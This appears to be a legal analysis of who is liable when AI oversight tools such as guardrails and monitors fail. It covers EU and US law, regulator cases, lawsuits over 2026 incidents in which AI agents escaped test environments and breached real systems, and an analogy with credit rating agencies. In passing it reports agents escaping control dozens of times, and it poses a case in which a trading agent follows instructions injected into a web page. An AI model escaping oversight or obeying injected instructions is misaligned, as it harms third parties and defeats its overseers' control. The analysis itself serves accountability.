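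The comparison with smoke alarms also depends on what the tool is for. A filter that blocks dangerous medical advice exists to prevent injury, but a fraud filter exists to prevent financial loss, which isn't "damage" under the Directive. The fraud filter's vendor could therefore argue that this factor doesn't apply.

A guardrail that lets unfiltered messages through when it is down, as Microsoft's does, may be easier to challenge as defective. Under recital 17, a product that relies on the internet and becomes unsafe when the connection fails could be defective. The same reasoning seems to apply to an assistant that keeps answering after its guardrail has stopped working.

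Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. This defence does not cover defects that came from software or an update under their control, such as a botched guardrail update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Manufacturers can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. That might work for a new kind of attack, but not for one that researchers had already published. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes this second defence and Germany keeps it.

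The vendor has another defence if the fault lies in the assistant's design or in the instructions the assistant's manufacturer gave the vendor. A clinic that turned off the scanning of replies would have trouble blaming the vendor. A hacker's or fraudster's contribution to the harm does not reduce either company's liability, but fault on the part of the injured person can reduce it.

### Which losses count?

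Only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation. A company can claim only in someone else's place, as a health insurer might after paying for a patient's treatment. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It has no minimum for property damage, whereas the old law had a €500 threshold.

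| Loss after an oversight tool fails | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A user needs treatment for diagnosed depression | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes someone's private photos, and there is no backup | Yes |
| The agent deletes files that a freelancer used both at work and at home | No, because data used even partly for work is excluded |
| A faulty command ruins a car that the freelancer uses both for work and privately | Yes, because property is excluded only if its use is exclusively professional |
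| A company loses its customer database | No |
| A fraudster takes a customer's savings | No, because this is pure economic loss |
| A hiring system discriminates against an applicant | No, although discrimination law may help |
| A monitor leaks a patient's messages | No, although data protection law may help |

These limits exclude much of the harm described so far. The bank's customer can't recover stolen savings, and the companies that AI models broke into in 2026 can't claim at all. The Directive also generally requires that someone has put the product on the market or into service, which is doubtful for an unreleased model under test.

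### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the evidence contains trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees it. The defendant may also have to create a document, such as a table of miss rates for each version of the guardrail, compiled from raw logs.

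The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the clinic might therefore get the clinic's chat records but not the vendor's test results, which is a good reason to sue both.

In some situations, the court must presume part of the claim unless the defendant disproves it.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The vendor does not produce its tests of an update |
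| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | A high-risk system lacks the logging that the AI Act requires |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | A defect | A guardrail lets every message through for a day |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect | The causal link | A filter stops recognising doses, and a patient takes too much |
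| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | The patient would have to explain how a machine-learning model works |

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so breaches of them will help few claimants before then. The last presumption is probably the most useful against an oversight vendor. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the model works.

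But "likely" has no set probability. For the guardrail that misses 80 messages where a competent one would miss 50, the chance that the defect caused a particular miss is 37.5%, so the claim still fails if "likely" means more than half. The presumption would help more if the chance were 67% and the claimant lived in a country whose courts normally demand near-certainty. Differences in national wording may add to the uncertainty. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding language than "excessive difficulties".

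### Who pays in the end

If the clinic and the vendor are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the whole amount from either. No contract can limit or exclude that liability towards the patient.

A contract between the clinic and the vendor can still affect how they split the compensation. Suppose the clinic pays a patient €200,000 for a failure that was entirely the vendor's fault. The clinic can seek the money from the vendor under national law, but if their contract validly caps the vendor's liability at annual fees of €24,000, the clinic bears the other €176,000. If the patient sues the vendor instead, the cap does not limit the vendor's liability to the patient.

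A small software maker, with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million, can agree with the company that integrates its software that the company won't seek any money back from it. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, which apply on the date the software went on the market. If a large security firm later buys a start-up, the start-up would therefore keep this protection for its earlier software. The rule is meant to support innovation, and it costs the patient nothing as long as the other company is solvent. However, the clinic could pay for a fault that only the vendor could have prevented.

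### One faulty update, two kinds of loss

Suppose a German company launches a wellbeing app in 2027. The app's AI assistant uses a vendor's guardrail to block replies that reinforce delusions. After a faulty update, the guardrail misses such replies for six weeks. A user becomes convinced that his neighbours are poisoning him, and a psychiatrist diagnoses a psychotic episode. The user spends €3,000 on treatment and loses €12,000 in pay.

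The app and the guardrail are both products, the vendor controlled the update, and a diagnosed illness that needs treatment is a personal injury. The guardrail was meant to prevent this kind of harm, so its failure is good evidence of a defect. If the claimant wins, he can recover the full €15,000, plus compensation for his suffering as far as German law allows.

Causation is the hard part to prove, because the companies will argue that he would have become ill anyway. Courts decide which harms are typical of a defect mainly from similar cases, and there are still few such cases. He could ask for the transcripts and, like a negligence claimant, for the same replies to be run through the previous version of the guardrail.

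Suppose a bank uses the same guardrail to screen what its AI trading agent reads. The faulty update also stops the guardrail from recognising instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The agent follows them, buys shares at an inflated price and loses €4 million. The bank can recover nothing under the Directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. It has to rely on its contract, which may cap the damages, or on a negligence claim.

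The result would be the same if the agent had traded with an individual client's money. JPMorgan leaves its AI agent's losses with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and the Directive doesn't cover lost money. A client who developed a diagnosed depression after losing their savings might be able to claim for the treatment, but not for the savings.

### Is an evaluation report a product?

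A written evaluation report almost certainly isn't a product. Recital 13 excludes information, including the content of media files and e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The same reasoning applies to a careless evaluator's report, so a person who relied on it would have to sue for negligence.

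If the software that ran the evaluation deletes someone's private files during a test, the exclusion for reports doesn't protect its maker, provided the software was on the market.

A monitor's vendor might invoke the same exclusion by arguing that an alert is only information. This argument is weak, because a smoke alarm also only warns people and is still a product. The argument is stronger for the wellbeing assistant, whose harmful output consisted of words. But the Directive expressly counts AI systems as products, and the assistant, unlike a newspaper, composes a new reply for each reader, so the courts will have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

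### National laws and the withdrawn directive

A directive generally takes effect through national laws, and those for this directive were due by 9 December 2026. Around August, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress, including Spain. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), Germany passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria had finished its consultation but had no government bill in parliament by 4 December.

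If a country is late in writing the Directive into national law, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state. The Commission can also take the state to court, but it first sends a letter. In September, it gave governments two months to reply to such letters about other directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

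In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Companies as well as individuals could have used it, and it would have covered any loss that national law recognised, including some purely financial losses. Courts could have ordered disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output.

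The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). He pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive as partial substitutes. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, had argued in an interview published a few days earlier that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims.

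Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the Parliament want liability rules back, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants them to cover testing and development. Covering those stages could help people harmed in incidents like the Irregular breaches. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari thinks the AI Act is enough. The withdrawn proposal would probably have done little against most oversight vendors, because claimants would still have had to prove fault and the vendors have few statutory duties to breach.

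### The position in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally limited it to tangible goods and things closely analogous to them. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is an unfavourable precedent for people harmed by a missed detection. A man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son days later. Rodgers sued the foundation behind the risk-scoring tool that the state's courts used. A federal appeals court held that the tool wasn't a product because it was neither distributed commercially nor similar enough to tangible property. A guardrail that a vendor sells at least avoids the first objection.

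Courts have been more receptive to claims about chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia sue Character.AI under product liability law over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge allowed claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not claims about the ideas expressed in its output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on the case. A missing or broken guardrail looks more like a design fault than an idea, which would help an injured user. In many states, though, the user would also have to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, which is close to proving negligence.

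Companies would do no better under American product liability law than in the EU, because it also generally excludes purely financial losses. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue the developers in federal court. A trained guardrail would probably count as an AI system under the bill. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

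## Deciding whom regulators can pursue

People harmed by a faulty oversight tool often have nobody they can successfully sue. A regulator can act without having lost money or signed a contract, but it needs a law that covers the company it wants to punish. It can usually find one for the company that used the tool. To punish the vendor, it generally has to show that the vendor misled its customers or that a law written for another industry covers the vendor's work.

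Few of the cases so far involve tools that monitor AI systems. Most involve software that does a similar job, such as picking out a few suspicious people or transactions from many harmless ones.

| Company | What the tool did wrong | Consequence | Did an outside vendor answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling Bank (UK, 2024) | Checked customers against only part of the sanctions list | Fine of £29 million, partly for other failings | No vendor involved, apparently |
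| Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2018) | Left out some 53,000 reports of large cash deposits | Penalty of A$700 million, partly for other failings | No vendor involved, apparently |
| Rite Aid (US, 2023) | Matched innocent shoppers to suspected thieves | Five-year ban on facial recognition, no fine | No |
| accessiBe (US, 2025) | Left websites inaccessible to disabled users | Payment of $1 million | Yes |
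| Evolv (US, 2024) | Missed knives and flagged laptops | Some schools could cancel their contracts, no fine | Yes |
| Workado (US, 2025) | Misjudged nearly half of the texts in a test | Ban on unsupported claims, no fine | Yes |
| TransUnion (US, 2021) | Matched people to the sanctions list by name alone | Damages of $60 million at trial, later much reduced | Yes, but not its own supplier |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought the cases against Rite Aid, accessiBe, Evolv and Workado. All four companies settled without a trial, so the FTC's descriptions of their products are allegations, not court findings.

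### Punishing the company that used the tool

Starling is a British bank that grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. British banks must not deal with people under financial sanctions, so Starling used software to check its customers against the government's sanctions list. In January 2023, Starling discovered that the software had been checking against only a fraction of the list since 2017. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks behave, called the bank's controls "shockingly lax" and fined it £28,959,426. The fine would have been about £41 million if Starling had not agreed to settle.

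According to the FCA's final notice, Starling had also agreed in 2021 to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its checks, but then opened more than 54,000 such accounts. The fine covers both failings, so other banks can't infer from it what a screening error alone would cost.

Starling could have found the error far more easily than a bank can measure a guardrail's miss rate, because the sanctions list is public. An employee could have picked ten names from it at random and typed them into the software. Even if the software had contained half the list, it would have matched all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts.

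Commonwealth Bank's error was in a program that reported cash deposits. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. In 2012 the bank introduced machines that accepted cash and credited it to accounts immediately. A software change that November gave deposits a new transaction code, but the bank did not update the reporting program to look for it. Over nearly three years the bank failed to send 53,506 reports on time, about 95% of those due from the machines. Those reports covered roughly A$625 million in cash.

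The bank admitted the late reports but argued that the court should treat them as a single course of conduct, because one coding error had caused them all. The argument has some merit, since the number of late reports depends mostly on how long the error lasted and how many people used the machines. But the bank could have caught the error at any time by comparing the number of large deposits with the number of reports. The Federal Court approved a penalty of A$700 million in June 2018. As with Starling, the penalty covered more than one failure, as the bank also admitted that its transaction monitoring had not worked as intended on 778,370 accounts.

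Starling writes its own banking software, apparently including the screening system, and Commonwealth Bank ran its own reporting program. The people who built these tools therefore worked for the company that paid the penalty, so neither case shows how a regulator would treat an outside vendor.

The British bank TSB is a better example, although the software that failed was its whole banking platform rather than an AI oversight tool. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform built and run by a sister company, Sabis, and many then couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million but did not fine Sabis. In 2023 they also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the outsourcing properly.

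#### Rite Aid and the vendor that promised nothing

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, bought its facial recognition system from outside the company. Between 2012 and 2020 it used the system in hundreds of shops to alert staff when a customer resembled someone the company suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed innocent customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. One of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. According to the FTC's complaint, more than 130 shops received over 900 alerts for the same suspect in one five-day period.

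One of Rite Aid's two vendors had disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its contract, but the FTC still faulted Rite Aid for failing to ask how accurate the system was, failing to test it, loading it with blurry photographs and keeping no proper record of false matches. The FTC acted under its power to stop "unfair" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

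The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid, which was already in bankruptcy, paid no fine and disputed the allegations. The FTC did not sue either vendor or name them in its complaint.

Rite Aid deserved much of the blame, because its own staff chose the photographs and confronted the customers. But the settlement applied only to Rite Aid, so the vendor could keep selling the same system to other chains with the same disclaimer. A bank whose guardrail vendor promises nothing about accuracy is in a position similar to Rite Aid's. The disclaimer protects the vendor from claims by the bank, and a regulator may use it as evidence that the bank should have been more careful.

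### Punishing the vendor for its claims

The FTC can also act against "deceptive" practices, meaning claims or omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. A company needs evidence for a specific level of performance before advertising it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the product injured anyone, so no one has to decide whether a competent tool would have caught a particular message.

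#### accessiBe and its customers

accessiBe sells a widget that website owners install with a line of code. The company advertised that its AI could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual technical standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, within 48 hours. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that the widget often failed at basic tasks such as making menus, headings, tables and images accessible. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid articles as independent reviews. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and to stop claiming that its automated products could make any website compliant unless it had evidence.

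Many customers had bought the widget to avoid lawsuits under the Americans with Disabilities Act, and some were sued anyway. A blind man sued Eyebobs, an online seller of glasses, although its website used accessiBe. Eyebobs settled in 2021 and agreed to improve the website's accessibility. In 2024 a New York dermatology practice, Tribeca Skin Center, filed a proposed class action against accessiBe. It alleged that it had faced an accessibility lawsuit despite using the widget, and that accessiBe had not provided the help with the lawsuit it had advertised.

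UsableNet, which sells accessibility services and competes with widget makers, counted more than 1,000 accessibility lawsuits in 2024 against businesses whose websites had accessibility widgets, about a quarter of the year's total. The count shows that businesses with widgets still get sued, but not how many of them would have been sued without one.

The FTC's settlement did little for these businesses. The widget cost small websites about $490 a year, so $1 million would refund a year's fee to roughly 2,000 customers. It would fall far short of covering their legal bills or website repairs.

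#### Evolv and Workado

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to detect weapons, and schools were among its main customers. The company claimed that the scanners would detect weapons but ignore harmless personal items, and that schools would need fewer staff than they did with metal detectors. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed knives and reacted to laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife through a scanner at a school in New York State and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC.

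Missed detections trade off with false alarms here, as they do in a guardrail, so a vendor that advertises very few of both has to prove both claims at the same setting.

Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. It paid nothing, and the injured student got nothing from the settlement. The company had to stop making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. For a school in a multi-year contract, the right to cancel may have been worth more than a small refund.

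Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that independent tests on general text found 53%. Flipping a coin would give about 50%. The FTC said the tool's model had been trained or adjusted to classify academic writing, while Workado sold it for all kinds of text. A vendor would make the same mistake by testing a guardrail on blunt English requests and selling it to a bank whose customers write in other languages.

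Workado's settlement became final in August 2025. The company had to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support, keep its evidence and tell customers about the settlement. It did not have to pay a fine or give refunds.

#### What an honest disclaimer protects

Deception cases depend on the vendor having made a false claim. In December 2024, the FTC brought one against IntelliVision, which had claimed that its facial-recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. Rite Aid's vendor made no comparable claim in its contract, so it would have been much harder to accuse of deception, although its system may have been as bad or worse.

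A careful guardrail vendor can leave the FTC little to call false by publishing no miss rate and warning customers to do their own testing. The agency could argue that selling a poor tool is unfair even without a false claim. But the vendor would reply that a bank, unlike a shopper in the Rite Aid case, could have tested the tool and avoided the injury.

The punishments are also light. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* made it harder for the agency to get money back for customers. The agency also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. If a company breaks an FTC order, the maximum civil penalty is more than $50,000 per violation, so a vendor has a stronger reason to be honest after it has been caught than before. Publicity may still help customers, since a bank that looks up a vendor can find the FTC's complaint for free.

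### Regulating the vendor's work directly

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three large American credit bureaus, began selling lenders a product that warned them if a customer's name matched one on the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other sanctioned people. The software compared only first and last names, even though TransUnion often had the customer's date of birth.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check and told him his name was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car in her own name. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file. It sent him a copy without the alert, then a separate letter that mentioned the possible match but didn't explain how to dispute it.

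Ramirez could sue because the product fell under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law. Companies covered by the Act must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and must show people what is in their files. If a company breaches the Act deliberately or recklessly, a court can award each person $100 to $1,000 without proof of how much they lost, as well as punitive damages.

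A vendor can't avoid the Act by promising its customers nothing. TransUnion told lenders only that a name was a match or a potential match, and the lenders were supposed to check further. TransUnion still had to have reasonable procedures, and it owed that duty to people like Ramirez, who were not its customers.

In an earlier case, *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), TransUnion argued that the Act didn't cover these alerts because another company, Accuity, kept the sanctions data separately. A federal appeals court rejected this argument, which would have let a credit bureau escape the Act by storing part of a person's file with a contractor. Accuity was not a defendant in that case or in Ramirez's, so the courts applied the law to the company that sold the alerts but not to its supplier.

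#### The damages and the Supreme Court's limits

Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people who had received similar letters. The jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of more than $60 million. An appeals court reduced the punitive damages, which lowered the total to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that most of these people couldn't sue in federal court. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses during the period covered by the case. The other 6,332 had no proof that their alerts had left the company's files. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared these alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. People suing under the Act had to show a concrete harm as well as a breach, and in a claim for damages,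 the risk that TransUnion might one day send out an alert did not count as a concrete harm.

At the appeals court's rates, the 1,853 people would have received about $9.1 million. The parties later settled for roughly that amount.

In his dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate. Because very few car buyers are on the sanctions list, most alerts were likely to be false.

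The ruling greatly weakens group claims when a tool wrongly flags people but nobody acts on the flags. If a fraud monitor marks 10,000 innocent customers as suspicious and the bank restricts 200 accounts, perhaps only those 200 could sue in federal court. The limit applies only to private claimants, so the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can enforce the same Act without showing that each person suffered a concrete harm. The Bureau advised companies in 2021 that matching people by name alone was illegal. It withdrew that advice in 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the Act itself hasn't changed.

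Credit-reporting law would cover only a few oversight vendors. It applies to companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people so that others can decide on matters such as credit, insurance or employment. A vendor that told several banks which applicants its monitor had flagged for suspected fraud might be covered if the banks used those flags to turn people down. The vendor of the bank's guardrail probably isn't covered, because the guardrail classifies messages and doesn't report on the people who wrote them. A firm that tests AI models isn't covered either.

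### State and federal action over the 2026 tests

Since the breaches during AI tests in 2026, American authorities have also relied mostly on consumer protection law and have mostly pursued OpenAI. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about the attack on Hugging Face. They told OpenAI that it "may have violated" state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that the testing was safe.

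The attorneys general couldn't enforce that request with a letter. They also asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, and warned that a court could punish it for losing them if a lawsuit followed. The categories include records of any earlier hacking test of the same kind and any other intrusion by OpenAI's models, which is broad enough to cover OpenAI's correspondence with Irregular about the breach during Irregular's tests.

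Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) describes an investigation, announced on 24 August, into whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. That law may be hard to apply to a test that no consumer bought or saw. The state would have an easier case if OpenAI had told the public that its tests were safer than they were.

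#### California's lawsuit

California has gone furthest. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities, the non-profit foundation and the company it oversees.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, although it had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control. He also claims that OpenAI admitted to his office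 that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and the number means little without OpenAI's definition of a loss of control.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, even a state that can subpoena records may know less about the incidents than OpenAI's own investigators.

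OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The first point is a fair comment on the choice of defendant, since Anthropic, Google and Meta also had models that broke into real systems. But it is a weak defence, because a company can break the law even if its competitors did too.

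The complaint rests on two California laws. One, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and lets the state seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations, as it did for Commonwealth Bank. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

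The other law concerns public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as clean air or a passable road. California courts have applied it to products before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous, and they eventually paid $305 million. OpenAI could argue that breaking into Hugging Face harmed one private company, not the public. Bonta answers that tests like these endanger any computer connected to the internet. That may persuade a court, but the court would be ordering changes mostly because of what could happen next time.

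#### The FTC's investigation

The FTC had begun looking at AI companies before any of this became public. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others over possible risks to consumers, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the start to the summer. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. An unnamed source cited in Curi's *Scoop* (2026) said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but would not discuss them further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

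The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering a deception case, like those against Evolv and Workado. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a developer who wrongly tells a model in a prompt that it has no internet access has not misled any customer, but that a sales presentation describing AI agents as running in contained environments could be a claim the FTC can test.

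The investigation has not led to a public accusation against either company. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

### Has anyone acted against a testing vendor?

No authority appears to have brought a case against a testing vendor over the 2026 incidents by early December. The closest development is the FTC's interest in METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as one of the organisations under investigation. Brinsa describes only a plan to request information from it. Curi's source also expected the FTC to send demands to outside AI organisations later, but did not name any.

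METR has seen internal evidence that the FTC would want, so it may be more of a witness than a suspect, and asking it for records does not amount to an accusation. The FTC would also have trouble bringing a case against METR, because the agency's power over unfair and deceptive practices generally doesn't extend to genuine non-profits. The request could still make outside evaluation harder, because AI companies may share less with evaluators if they expect a regulator to read the material, and evaluators may write more cautiously.

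Irregular is a business, so it doesn't have that protection. It is based in Tel Aviv, but the FTC can act against foreign companies whose conduct causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States. If Irregular told its customers that its test network was sealed when it wasn't, the FTC could in theory treat the claim as deceptive, even though those customers are businesses. It is still unclear whether Irregular made that claim, but the FTC could get the contract or the test specification from Anthropic or OpenAI without going to Israel.

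An unfairness case would fit the harm better. The owners of the breached systems had no say in the tests and couldn't reasonably have avoided them. But the FTC would have to show that the injury was substantial, and none of the companies has reported large losses.

California could also add defendants. Besides the two OpenAI entities, its complaint names "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add parties whose names or roles it learns later. The state could add an outside tester this way if it can connect the tester to the conduct in the complaint. That would be difficult for the attack at the centre of the case, because OpenAI ran that test in its own environment.

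## How credit rating agencies were held to account

Credit rating agencies, like AI evaluators, sell opinions that third parties rely on, but courts and regulators have been dealing with rating agencies for much longer. After the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies faced investors' lawsuits, government penalties and new liability laws.

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The scale runs from AAA, or triple-A, down to D for a borrower in default. Ratings of BBB− and above are investment grade, and lower ones are speculative grade, or "junk". Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch dominate the market.

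### From private opinion to legal requirement

The agencies began as publishers that sold information to investors. Demos, an American think tank, traces their official role to the 1930s, when regulators told banks to buy only bonds that the major agencies rated investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began officially recognising certain agencies and using their ratings in its rules.

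Other rules rewarded high ratings. From 2002, an American bank needed about $4 million of its own capital to back $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million to back the same amount of triple-A securities made from similar loans. The rating was therefore worth money to the bank even if it contained no information.

In the 1970s the agencies also stopped relying on investors' subscriptions and began to charge issuers, the organisations whose debt they rate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) attributes this partly to the photocopier, which let investors copy reports without paying. An issuer that expected a low rating from one agency could now take its business to another. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three agencies' revenues grew from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than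 $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex financial products.

Investors had reason to accept the ratings, since few could analyse thousands of loans themselves. Regulators also relied on the ratings. Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs* quotes the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, as saying that many regulators, including the SEC, had wrongly assumed that triple-A securities would always be easy to sell.

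### How a wrong correlation makes a security look safe

Most of the complex products were pools of loans that a bank had divided into safer and riskier claims. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains the method with two bonds, and it works the same way with mortgages. Suppose two mortgages each pay $1 or nothing, and each has a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it fails if either mortgage defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do.

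If *p* is each mortgage's chance of default and *ρ* is the correlation between the defaults, the chance that both default is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation | Chance that the senior claim fails | Chance that the junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two claims together lose 20 cents on average in every row, so higher correlation only moves risk from the junior claim to the senior one. An agency that assumes a correlation of 0 when the true figure is 0.2 will estimate the senior claim's risk at about a third of its real level, even if it has judged each mortgage perfectly. Larger pools make the error worse. With three mortgages, the safest claim fails 0.1% of the time if defaults are independent and 10% of the time if they always happen together.

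Banks then repeated the process with the riskier claims. If two junior claims come from separate pools and each has a 19% chance of failing, a new senior claim on the pair fails only 3.6% of the time. This assumes that the mortgages default independently, which they don't when house prices fall across a whole country. Products built this way are called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, they created new demand for the riskier claims, which had been hard to sell.

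Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calculated in *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* that Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. The Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. A downgrade isn't a default, and many of these securities still paid most of what they owed. But some downgrades were severe. Coval and colleagues cite 30 triple-A claims on CDOs that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, 27 of which were later downgraded to junk.

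The Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", though four of its ten members dissented from the report, as Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. The Commission also blamed major firms and investors for relying blindly on ratings.

### The defence that a rating is an opinion

American agencies had long argued that ratings are opinions, which the First Amendment protects as free speech. The argument worked best when an agency had published its view to the public, as a newspaper does. In the 1990s a Colorado school district sold bonds without hiring Moody's, and Moody's published an article calling the district's financial outlook negative. The district sued, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999 because the statement was too vague to be proved false. In other cases, courts required claimants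 to prove that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Few investors could prove this without first seeing the agency's internal records.

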